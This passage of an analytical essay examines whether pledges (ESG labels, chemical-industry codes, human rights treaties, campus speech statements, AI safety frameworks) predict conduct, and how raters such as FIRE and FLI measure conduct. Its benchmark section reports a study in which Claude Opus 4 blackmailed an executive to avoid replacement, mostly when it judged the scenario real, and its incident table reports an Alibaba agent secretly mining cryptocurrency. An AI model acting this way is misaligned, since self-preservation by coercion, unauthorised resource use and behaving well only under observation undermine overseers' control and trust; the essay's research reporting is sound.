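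In a second test, Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared the holdings of 147 US mutual funds that called themselves ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with those of 2,428 ordinary funds run by the same managers in the same years. The companies in the ESG funds had higher ESG scores, but they also broke labour laws more often and paid larger penalties for environmental violations. They had somewhat fewer consumer protection violations.

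The main comparison adjusts for the funds' mix of industries but not for the size of the companies they hold. A large company has more workplaces where an inspector might find a violation, and more staff to write sustainability reports, so size could explain part of the result. Raghunandan and Rajgopal think that fund managers rely on the scores and that the scores reward disclosure.

Funds did better on emissions when an outside firm awarded the label. Morningstar, an investment research firm, gives a "Low Carbon" designation based on a fund's holdings. ESG funds with the designation held companies with lower emissions per dollar of revenue than the same managers' ordinary funds, and ESG funds without it did not. This is partly circular, since Morningstar looks at emissions when it awards the label. The designated funds were no better than ordinary funds on environmental violations, which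 Morningstar did not check.

### Why raters disagree

ESG raters often reach different verdicts on the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six prominent rating agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores. They sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three sources. Scope is whether a rater considers a subject, such as lobbying, at all. Measurement is which evidence it uses to assess the subject, and weight is how much the subject counts towards the score.

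Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight. Two raters who both score labour practices can differ because one looks for a written policy and the other counts court cases, and changing the weights would not remove that difference. Weights can matter more on a scorecard with a few large items. For example, FIRE's 3-point endorsements affect the middle of its ranking.

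The study also found that a rater's overall view of a company influenced that company's scores in particular categories. FLI's panel may have the same problem. The study measures disagreement between agencies, so it cannot show which agency is right.

In a later article, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argued that ESG scores still contain useful information, especially about stock returns. They opposed requiring all raters to use one standard, because that would lock in an imperfect measure and companies would learn to manipulate it. A link with stock returns is useful to an investor, but it is weak evidence of whether a company treats its workers well.

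### Legal rules and what firms experience

Until 2021, the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a scorecard of countries' business regulations. Lawyers and other experts estimated how long procedures such as getting a construction permit should take under the law. The Bank also surveyed firms about how long these procedures had actually taken.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the legal estimates in *Doing Business* with surveys of firms for three procedures. They concluded that the estimates did not summarise firms' experience "even modestly well". For construction permits, practice was laxer than the written rule. The median was 177 days in *Doing Business* and 30 days in the surveys, according to *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), a summary of the research by the think tank LIRNEasia.

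Averages also hid large differences within countries. An earlier paper from the same research, *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, gives the example of Ecuador, where *Doing Business* put the time to start a business at 65 days. Of 265 Ecuadorean firms that reported getting an operating licence, the fastest tenth took a day or less and the slowest tenth took 60 days or more.

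The legal estimates could also miss changes over time. Ideas for India's *Doing Business in India* reports that the estimate for a construction permit in Delhi and Mumbai was 190 days in both 2014 and 2016, while the wait reported by Indian manufacturers rose from 31 to 52 days. The article warns against assuming that the longer wait was simply bad news.

The surveys behind these comparisons record the waits only of firms that got a permit, so they leave out any that gave up. The experts and the firms may also have been thinking of different kinds of building. Neither problem easily explains why firms in the same country reported such different waits.

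Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's explanation is that strict rules and weak enforcement leave room for "deals" between firms and officials. *Deals versus Rules*, a study of African firms by Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, opens with a saying attributed to a Peruvian president, "For my friends, anything; for my enemies, the law." Campus speech codes carry a similar risk. If officials seldom enforce a restrictive code, most students may speak freely, but an administrator can still use it against a student they want to punish.

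### The chemical industry's pledge

Responsible Care, a US chemical industry programme, is the closest business precedent for AI safety frameworks. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify an amount. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by 2000.

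*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required these facilities to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not sped up members' improvement.

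The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss the programme's main benefit.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of joining the programme from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They relied on the rule that a company joins with all its plants. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey helps persuade Dow Chemical to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the programme gives a fairer test of the effect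 of joining.

The data covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership did not reduce pollution relative to the number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than that of equivalent non-members, a gap larger than the average yearly decline across all plants.

The method assumes that better technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper for the same company to clean up another. This is a weakness because Responsible Care was meant to work partly through sharing good practice. The number of employees is also an imperfect measure of a plant's output.

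Responsible Care's vice president, Terry Yosie, said that the programme had been "significantly changed" during 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Before then, members did not need third-party certification. Both studies end before the change, so they are evidence about a pledge that nobody outside the industry verified, not about Responsible Care today.

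Heavier polluters were more likely to sign, which is worrying for a rater because points for membership would favour them. In the earlier formula for a rating's accuracy, this corresponds to a negative value of p, the correlation between declarations and conduct. With p at −0.2 and half the weight on declarations, a rating's correlation with true conduct would be 0.63, compared with 0.71 if the declarations were pure noise.

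### Investors and chief executives

Investment managers who sign the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment promise to take ESG issues into account. Kim and Yoon, as reported by Raghunandan and Rajgopal, compared US fund managers before and after they signed and found that inflows rose by 4.3% while the ESG scores of the funds' holdings did not improve. In Spence's terms, signing brought a reward but was not difficult enough to deter poor performers.

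*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon et al., 2022) compared the portfolios of institutions that had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment with those of institutions that had not. American signatories held companies with no better ESG scores than other American investors did, while signatories elsewhere tended to hold better-rated companies.

Both studies use ESG scores as the outcome. If the scores mostly reflect how much companies disclose, a signatory could move its money into companies that pollute less but publish little, and the studies would show no improvement. A signatory could also appear to improve by buying shares in companies that write long reports. The studies test whether investors chose highly rated companies, which is only part of what the pledge was supposed to achieve.

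In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a Business Roundtable statement that a corporation should serve its workers, customers and communities as well as its shareholders. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared the signatories with other companies in the same industries and found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often. But the signatories were among the country's largest companies, and much of the record of violations predates the statement, so the comparison is better evidence of which kinds of companies signed than of how signing affected their conduct.

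The legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) asked companies who within the company had approved the decision to sign the statement. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, they report that the board of directors had not approved it at 47 of the 48 companies that replied. Companies that did not reply may have differed. A board normally votes on a major change of corporate purpose, so most of these companies' chief executives probably did not expect the statement to change much.

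### Human rights treaties

A government that ratifies a human rights treaty accepts a legal duty, so ratification is a firmer declaration than a corporate pledge. Enforcement is usually weak, however. UN committees review governments' reports and criticise them, but cannot fine a government or remove an official.

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, studied 166 countries over nearly 40 years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that had not. After she adjusted for other influences, such as wealth and war, ratification often made no difference and was sometimes associated with worse practice. She suggested that governments may ratify to relieve pressure for real change. In fully democratic countries, however, ratification was associated with better conduct.

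Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*. They followed about 150 states from 1976 to 1999 and measured killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. States that had ratified more of the main UN treaties were no less repressive, and in some analyses they were more repressive. But states whose citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations repressed less. They concluded that treaties had helped make human rights a standard that activists could use, even against governments that ratified insincerely.

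In both studies, governments chose whether to ratify. A government that expected unrest might ratify to win approval abroad and then crack down when the unrest came. The treaty would look harmful even if it had no effect. Statistical adjustments can remove this bias only as far as the researcher can measure what the government expected.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) argues that a treaty should matter most in countries that are partly democratic or moving towards democracy, because people there have both a reason to use it and the means to do so. Citizens of a stable democracy already have most of the rights in question, and those of a harsh dictatorship risk too much by demanding them. In the countries between these extremes, a treaty can put a subject on the national agenda, give lawyers an argument in court and help campaigners recruit supporters.

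Her statistics broadly fit this account. Ratifying the UN convention against torture was associated with less torture in these in-between countries, but made little difference in stable democracies or dictatorships. Because governments choose whether to ratify, she used factors that influence ratification but should not directly affect conduct, such as a country's legal tradition and how hard its constitution makes ratification. This method works only if those factors affect conduct solely through ratification, and a legal tradition could easily affect how courts treat prisoners. Dividing the countries into groups also leaves fewer cases in each, so the estimates are less certain than they would be for the whole sample.

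### How stricter monitors can hide an improvement

Most of this research measures conduct by coding the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* that the people who write these reports have become stricter. They have better access to victims, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. A country could therefore receive the same score in 1980 and 2010 even though its police had become less violent.

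This can make treaties look harmful, because ratifications accumulate over time. The invented example below has 100 countries in two periods. A higher score means more abuse, and monitors add 3 points to every country's score in the later period.

| | Ratifiers, true abuse | Ratifiers, recorded abuse | Others, true abuse | Others, recorded abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early period: 20 ratifiers, 80 others | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
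| Later period: 80 ratifiers, 20 others | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Average over both periods | 4.2 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

Ratifiers behave better in each period, but pooling the recorded scores across periods makes them look worse because most of their scores come from the period with stricter scoring. Comparing countries only within the same period would avoid this error, but it would not help a researcher who tracked one country before and after it ratified.

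To estimate how far standards had shifted, Fariss also used records of events such as genocides and political mass killings. Researchers compile these records after the fact and revise them as new information appears, so he assumed that their standard had stayed constant. His statistical model uses both the annual reports and the event records to estimate a country's true respect for rights, which nobody observes directly. It lets the threshold for each score in the annual reports change from year to year but keeps the thresholds for the event records fixed. If the reports get worse while the event records improve, the model attributes the difference to stricter reporting.

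With this correction, respect for human rights had improved since about the 1980s, and ratifying the torture convention was associated with better conduct instead of worse. This association does not show that ratification improved conduct, because governments that are becoming less violent may also be more willing to ratify.

The result also depends heavily on the event records. Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that the improvement comes largely from data on mass killings. Governments may have stopped committing massacres but continued to torture prisoners. If so, the annual reports would be right, and the change in standards inferred from the model would actually be a difference between two kinds of abuse. The dispute leaves the average effect of treaties uncertain, and Hathaway's negative results are no longer reliable evidence that ratification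 makes governments behave worse.

### What the more successful pledges had

The table shows who could check each pledge and what a breach could lead to. Its last two rows do the same for universities and AI developers.

| Declaration | Who could check it | What a breach could lead to | Link with conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Each member assessed itself | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | None, or slower improvement |
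| US nuclear operators' safety programme | An industry institute, backed by a federal regulator | The regulator could shut a plant | Fewer risks, according to a case study |
| Torture convention in a dictatorship | UN committee | Criticism from abroad | Little |
| Torture convention in a partly democratic country | Local courts, lawyers and campaigners | Lawsuits and domestic protest | Better, according to Simmons |
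| Chicago Statement at a private university | Students, staff, FIRE and journalists | Mainly bad publicity | No sound test |
| AI safety framework covered by California law | The developer, the state and watchdogs | Fines | No sound test |

The clearest contrast with Responsible Care is the nuclear programme, whose Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected members itself. King and Lenox, drawing on an account by the scholar Joseph Rees, report that the institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees judged the programme highly successful, but one industry with no comparison group cannot show which feature mattered. Nuclear operators were also few, and they faced less competition than chemical companies because government regulated their business.

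King and Lenox concluded that industry pledges may need "informed outsiders" who can both see what members do and punish them. Simmons's campaigners partly fit that description because they know local conditions and can go to court. In these cases, the people who could check a promise could also act on it, so we cannot tell from this evidence how much either ability would achieve alone.

Like Simmons's in-between countries, universities have people who can quote a promise back at officials, including students, professors and campaigners. FIRE did this at Kansas State. Her argument implies that the Chicago Statement would matter most where local critics are well organised and administrators might either keep or break its promises. But Columbia's record shows that publicity has limits.

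AI developers look more like chemical companies than nuclear operators. They are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete much harder. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that such codes arise in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Because one company's accident damages the reputation of the others, the industry has a reason to make joint promises, and each company has a reason to sign and leave the expensive work to its competitors.

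A weak pledge may still prepare the way for law. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that Responsible Care had much in common with what Congress later required under the Clean Air Act, which made companies list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident might happen and write a plan to prevent one. California similarly required large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which several of them had first written voluntarily. Studies that compare signatories with non-signatories do not measure this benefit, because the law then applies to both.

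The chemical industry differs most from AI in how much public data exists on companies' conduct. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because every large plant, member or not, had to report its emissions to the federal government each year. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No public register records how often each AI developer's tests go wrong, or how close a model came to causing serious harm.

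## How reliable are measures of conduct?

King and Lenox could compare chemical plants fairly because they knew each plant's size as well as its emissions. Raters of universities and AI developers seldom have comparable data. They count the incidents they hear about, survey a few hundred students or run standard tests on a model, and any of these methods can rank institutions incorrectly.

### Counting disruptions without counting events

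Ned Hall, a philosophy professor at Harvard, gave The Harvard Crimson an example of what he considers a glaring flaw in FIRE's method. University A invites 100 controversial speakers in a year, and protesters disrupt three of the events. University B invites five, and protesters disrupt one. Protesters disrupt a much smaller share of the events at A, but A gets the lower score.

The table works through his example, using FIRE's 2026 penalty of 3 points for a substantial disruption.

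| | University A | University B |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial events | 100 | 5 |
| Substantial disruptions | 3 | 1 |
| Disruption rate | 3% | 20% |
| Penalty in the first year | 9 points | 3 points |
| Penalty from the third year, if every year is the same | 18 points | 6 points |

In the first year, A falls 6 points behind B, which is the most a university can gain from both endorsements combined. The gap later doubles because FIRE also counts what remains of older penalties.

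Ryne Weiss, FIRE's director of research, replied that disruptions matter because students learn from them that their rights are "contingent upon the approval of your classmates". This is a fair defence of counting incidents. A student who hears that protesters stopped three speakers may feel less free than one who hears about a single case, whatever the rate. But students also learn about their rights from the 97 talks that went ahead at A, and FIRE gives no points for them. At A's rate of disruption, each further controversial invitation lowers the expected score by 0.09 points, so a university can avoid this loss by inviting nobody controversial.

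Weiss also pointed to the bonuses for responding well. At Harvard, the bonus after the glitter protest cancelled the 2-point penalty. A university that handled every attempted disruption this well would lose no points by hosting more speakers. But even the largest bonus doesn't fully offset a substantial disruption, so the problem remains, though it is smaller than Hall's example suggests.

Ranking by rate would put A ahead, but rates based on a few events are unreliable. B's one disruption in five events is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. If both universities had the same true rate and the four disruptions fell at random among their 105 events, B would have at least one of them about 18% of the time.

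A rater can reduce this problem by pulling rates from small samples towards the average. Suppose protesters typically disrupt 5% of controversial events. The rater adds 20 imaginary events, one of them disrupted, to each university's record. A's rate becomes 4/120, or 3.3%, and B's becomes 2/25, or 8%, so B still looks worse, but by much less.

Calculating the share of controversial events that face deplatforming or attempted disruption requires a list that includes the events that passed quietly. FIRE's *2025 College Free Speech Rankings* (2024) listed four deplatformings and four attempted disruptions at Harvard. Those eight incidents would be 8% of 100 controversial events but only 2% of 400. Universities could compile a list from room bookings, but they would have a reason to label ordinary lectures controversial, since a longer list would lower their rate.

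FIRE's databases record both failed and successful attempts to stop events, so a rater could calculate the share of attempts in which officials gave in. That share would depend on what counts as an attempt. Christopher Eisgruber, Princeton's president, ridiculed FIRE's inclusion of New York University students who wanted to replace their graduation speaker with someone more famous. FIRE replied that its definition is public and does not depend on how serious anyone thinks an incident was. That consistency is valuable, but counting half-hearted petitions that failed would make officials look firmer than they had needed to be.

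### Incidents that nobody records

FIRE learns of many incidents from news reports. Pippa Norris, a political scientist at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson that this skews the data because journalists cover bad news at famous universities more than elsewhere. FIRE's reviewers can reject a case, but they cannot add one that nobody reported, so FIRE may undercount incidents at a small college with no student newspaper.

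Campus crime statistics have the same weakness, even though the Clery Act requires American colleges that take federal student aid to publish them every year. In *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015), the law professor Corey Rayburn Yung examined large universities that the federal government had audited for compliance. He found that the number of sexual assaults they reported rose by about 44% during an audit, then returned to its earlier level.

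Universities probably recorded a larger share of assaults during auditors' visits, since the actual number of assaults is unlikely to have risen and fallen with those visits. A parent comparing the published figures would therefore have thought a university was more dangerous in the years when it counted most carefully.

The Future of Life Institute records serious incidents at AI companies, and outsiders learned of them in very different ways.

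| Company | Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | During training, an AI agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency | Its developers described it in a research paper |
| Anthropic | Hackers used its coding tool against about 30 targets | Anthropic announced it |
| DeepSeek | An unsecured database exposed over a million records, including users' chats | Wiz, a security company, found it |
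| Meta | It allegedly let minors use romantic chatbots despite staff warnings, which Meta disputes | A court unsealed filings in a lawsuit by New Mexico |
| Z.ai | Its chatbot collected more data than users had authorised | A Chinese government centre named the company |

Raters might never have heard of the first two cases if the companies had not reported them. Alibaba's researchers learned of the behaviour from a firewall alert, so a company with weaker monitoring could have had the same incident with nothing on its record. Expert graders can make allowances for candour, as FLI's reviewers did when they credited Alibaba with handling the problem properly, but a simple count of incidents makes no such allowance, as the earlier example of two developers with different testing habits showed.

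FLI also lists incidents without dividing them by the number of users. Its entry for OpenAI is long and includes criminal investigations and wrongful-death lawsuits, but a chatbot with many users will be involved in more such cases than one with few, even if the risk to each user is the same. A fair rate would also need the number of conversations about self-harm or violence, which only the company could supply.

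Reviewers disagreed about how to treat an empty record. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported any retaliation. FLI warns that documented incidents and benchmarks probably understate the harm AI does, partly because some harms, such as damage to users' independent thinking, are hard to trace to a product.

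### What a few hundred students can tell a rater

FIRE's 2027 survey included 341 students at Indiana University and 243 at Notre Dame, according to Hinnefeld. When answers to a yes-or-no question split evenly, the 95% margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the sample size. The margin is therefore about 5.3 points for Indiana, 6.3 for Notre Dame, and 8.8 for Claremont McKenna, which had 125 respondents when it came first in the 2026 edition.

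This uncertainty is too small to explain large differences between universities. At Indiana, 68% of students thought that shouting down a speaker was acceptable at least in rare cases, compared with 56% at Notre Dame. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so the 12-point gap is probably real, but a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The overall score is steadier than any single question because it averages many answers. Its error depends on how much students at the same university differ. If individual students' total survey scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, two universities with identical student bodies and 250 respondents each could differ by up to about 2 points through sampling alone. Two Texas universities in the 2027 table were 3 points and 69 places apart, and in that part of the table a 2-point difference would correspond to more than 40 places.

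These margins also assume a random sample. College Pulse recruits students through web advertisements, emails and partnerships with campus groups, then weights the answers by characteristics such as race, gender and class year. Weighting can correct the results if the panel has too few seniors, but not if its seniors are more interested in politics than other seniors. FIRE acknowledges that question wording and order can also cause errors.

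Eisgruber raised a different objection, that politeness and tact require some self-censorship, so a high figure need not be alarming. FIRE answered that its question now defines self-censorship as withholding views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences. In 2021, before FIRE added the definition, 21% of students said they often censored themselves. The figure has since been between 24% and 28%, depending on the setting. If students had mostly been reporting good manners, the stricter wording should have reduced the figure.

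FIRE has the stronger argument, but its definition combines fears that a university can address with fears that it largely cannot. An administration decides whom to discipline, but it has little control over whether students exclude a classmate from a party. Fear of either lowers the university's score in the same way.

Wellesley College commissioned its own survey, which gives some support to FIRE's results. Of the 2,281 students invited, 668 responded, and 36.8% of respondents were reluctant to share views on controversial topics in class. A college vice president called the results similar to FIRE's in some ways. This suggests that FIRE's estimate of the general level of reluctance at Wellesley is reasonable, but it doesn't show that FIRE can rank 261 colleges reliably.

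Students' answers also change in response to events, as they did at Barnard and Columbia after the protests there. Angela Erickson, FIRE's vice president of research, told The EduLedger that a single egregious incident can destroy students' trust and make a university fall sharply in the rankings.

If officials behaved badly, students are right to trust them less. But the survey is not an independent check on the incident database, because news coverage of a case can affect both. A case that stayed out of the news may affect neither, even if it was as bad as a famous one.

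### What safety benchmarks capture

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Benchmarks avoid some of the problems with incident counts because every model is given the same test and the total number of questions is known. The Future of Life Institute used four collections in its Summer 2026 index.

HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests, most of which check whether a model refuses harmful requests. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how many prompts a model refuses out of 5,694 that break rules drawn from laws and company policies. TrustLLM covers subjects such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests six behaviours, including lying under pressure and answering hazardous questions about viruses.

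The table gives some of the results. XSTest is the part of HELM Safety that tests whether a model avoids harm without becoming unhelpful. FLI labels the virus test results as refusal rates but averages them as though lower numbers were better, so the figures appear to be the share of hazardous questions each model answered.

| Developer's model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | XSTest (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Hazardous virus questions answered | CAIS average (lower is better) |
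|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 42% | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 84% | 42.3 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 44% | 47.1 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 98% | 54.5 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 99.5% | 56.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 99.5% | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 100% | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 100% | 69.3 |

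Mistral's model does poorly on all the tests, but their results conflict on much else. Alibaba's model came first on HELM Safety, yet it seems to have answered nearly every hazardous question about viruses. Refusing a crude request for a weapon is a different skill from recognising danger in an expert's technical question.

The results for Z.ai suggest that a rater who used AIR-Bench alone would reward developers for making their models too cautious. Z.ai's model had the best score on AIR-Bench but the worst on XSTest. Every AIR-Bench prompt deserves a refusal, so a useless model that refused everything would get full marks.

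A company can also score well on tests while its products cause harm in ordinary use. xAI's model came third on the CAIS average and had the lowest score for harmful behaviour in text adventure games. Neither result covered its image generator. FLI cites an estimate that Grok created about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, roughly 23,000 of them depicting children.

Some benchmark scores are wrong or missing. Google DeepMind's model scored zero on a multiple-choice test of social bias in HELM Safety. Random guessing would score about a third, so the model probably failed to give answers in the expected format. The model's published HELM Safety average of 0.87 matches the mean of the other four tests. Counting the zero would have lowered it to 0.70, close to Mistral's score. Meta's newest model has no results in any of the four collections.

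The test results apply only to a model as its developer supplies it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone download and modify their leading models, and FLI found no safeguards that would survive tampering. Z.ai's high refusal rate therefore doesn't apply to a copy that someone has modified to remove the refusals.

Researchers have also questioned whether safety benchmarks measure safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues that FLI cites, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined measure of their general ability. Many of the safety scores rose with general ability, including those on a popular test of truthfulness. On such a test, the developer with the most powerful model can appear to be the most careful.

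A test that correlates with ability can still be useful, because a model that makes fewer false statements is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. But the score is weak evidence of how much effort the model's developer put into safety, which is what a scorecard of developers is supposed to compare. FLI included the CAIS collection because its tests measure traits that do not automatically improve as models get larger.

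A harder problem is that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where they discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it described the scenario as real, but in only 6.5% of those where it described it as a test.

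That comparison doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because Anthropic did not control which runs the model treated as real. Anthropic found stronger evidence later in 2025, when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and suppressed patterns inside the model associated with recognising tests. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Meta had an outside group, Apollo Research, check its Muse Spark model for this ability before release, but public benchmark scores are not corrected for it. Two models with the same score may therefore behave quite differently once people start using them.

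### Records of the past and events that have not happened

Conduct records can also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, FIRE's Stevens told Washington Square News (2025) that NYU had fewer speech incidents lowering its score than Barnard and Columbia. NYU's score had risen from 44.3 to 48.2, partly because older penalties had faded. A year later NYU came last of 261 institutions with 44.97, and FIRE blamed penalties for the university's handling of several controversies, according to UnHerd (2026).

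Some such swings are probably luck. Suppose a university averages two controversies a year and they occur independently. It will have none in about 14% of years and four or more in another 14%. At 3 points per controversy, its scores in these two kinds of year will differ by at least 12 points, even though the university hasn't changed.

Universities complain about this volatility. Vanderbilt told The Vanderbilt Hustler that "severe swings" from year to year were one sign of an unscientific method. At a meeting of more than 100 higher education leaders, nearly two-thirds agreed that FIRE's rankings are inaccurate, according to Time. Their opinion is weak evidence because FIRE grades their institutions, but the arithmetic supports the complaint about volatility.

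Past conduct is least informative about disasters. If one AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 50 chance, the second is 20 times as dangerous. But the first has a 99.5% chance of a clean record after five years, and the second has a 90% chance, so a clean record barely helps a rater tell them apart.

More releases would not help quickly either. If a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, and each new model differs from the last.

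These figures strengthen the case for reading safety frameworks, since a written plan may be some of the only evidence available. But plans are also hard to validate, because if no catastrophe has happened, nobody can check whether companies with better plans are better at preventing one.

Raters can look for conduct before a disaster that should matter during one. OpenAI told FLI that it can withdraw a model worldwide, and it did so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The problem was minor, but the withdrawal showed that the procedure worked. Raters can also look for uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much an AI model helps people carry out a dangerous task. FLI found that no company had run one on the leading model it assessed.

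### Misreported outcomes

Institutions can also falsify or misreport data about outcomes. In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, checked the figures behind the university's joint second place in the *U.S. News & World Report* college ranking. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus used the university's public class directory to estimate that the true share was between 63% and 67%.

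Columbia later admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods, and it published a corrected figure of 57%. It fell to 18th in the next edition. The error may not have been deliberate, but it favoured Columbia, and the publisher had accepted the number without noticing the mistake.

Class size is a measure of what a university does, but it was less reliable than a signed statement in one respect, because it was harder to check. Anyone can confirm that a university has signed the Chicago Statement, but a mathematician on Columbia's own staff had to work through thousands of class listings to show that its reported class sizes were wrong.

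## How can a scorecard give declarations the weight they deserve?

Conduct records also contain errors, so dropping declarations from a scorecard is not enough to fix it. But a rater can change how declarations earn points, and that change alone can reverse the institutions' ranking.

### Three ways to score the same institutions

Ash, Birch and Cedar are invented institutions. Each earns 10 declaration points per promise and a separate conduct score from 0 to 100. Ash has made many promises but has a weak record, Birch has made few but has a strong record, and Cedar is middling on both.

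With simple addition, a scorecard counts every promise in full. With separate grades, it gives one letter for declarations and one for conduct, with an A for 80 points or more and a lower letter for each 20 points below that. With credit on verification, it counts a promise only after events have tested it and the institution has kept it.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration points | 90 | 20 | 50 |
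| Conduct points | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| Promises kept / broken / untested | 3 / 4 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 1 |
| Simple addition | 120 (1st) | 100 (3rd) | 110 (2nd) |
| Separate grades, declarations and conduct | A and D | D and A | C and B |
| Credit on verification | 60 (3rd) | 100 (1st) | 90 (2nd) |
| Credit on verification, minus 10 for each broken promise | 20 (3rd) | 100 (1st) | 80 (2nd) |

Ash ranks first by simple addition and last when promises earn credit only once verified. Birch has 100 points either way, but it rises from last to first because the other two lose credit for broken or untested promises. Cedar stays in the middle.

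Separate grades don't produce an overall ranking. A student who wants to know how Ash treats speakers can read the D, and a campaigner looking for promises to quote can start from the A. But many readers want a single number, and some will average the two letters themselves, which is equivalent to simple addition. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks and current harms separately but then averages all six of its domains, so a reader who sees only the overall grade can't tell how a company did on each.

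A rater who does publish a single number can also publish the weights and a sensitivity test, which recalculates the ranking with different weights. In the example, Birch leads and Ash comes last when declarations carry less than 40% of the weight. Above 43%, Ash leads and Birch comes last. Cedar leads only between 40% and 43%. Readers could then see that the ranking depends mainly on the rater's choice of weight.

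FIRE publishes its point values, so outsiders with the component scores can run such a test. They can't do this for FLI's ratings, because FLI lets each expert choose how to weigh the evidence within a domain. Publishing weights also shows institutions which points are easiest to earn, but it still seems better than keeping the formula secret, which would also hide the rater's mistakes.

Credit that depends on verification comes slowly. Indiana University would have received nothing in September 2026 for the statement it adopted in February, and a sincere reformer would wait as long as an insincere one. If a university faces a relevant controversy once every two years on average, and controversies occur independently, there is a 22% chance that three years will pass without a test. An AI developer's promise about what it will do when a model could help build a biological weapon may go untested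 until such a model exists. For promises like that, grading the quality of the plan separately works better than waiting, and a rater could also accept a rehearsal observed by outsiders.

Deducting points for broken promises may be unfair because it can penalize an institution twice for the same act. If Ash cancels a lecture after promising not to, it loses both conduct points and promise points, while an institution that promised nothing loses only conduct points. The extra penalty is defensible because students may have enrolled because of the promise. But it also gives Ash a reason to avoid making promises, since it scores 20 with its nine promises and would score 30 with none.

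### Ranges instead of exact ranks

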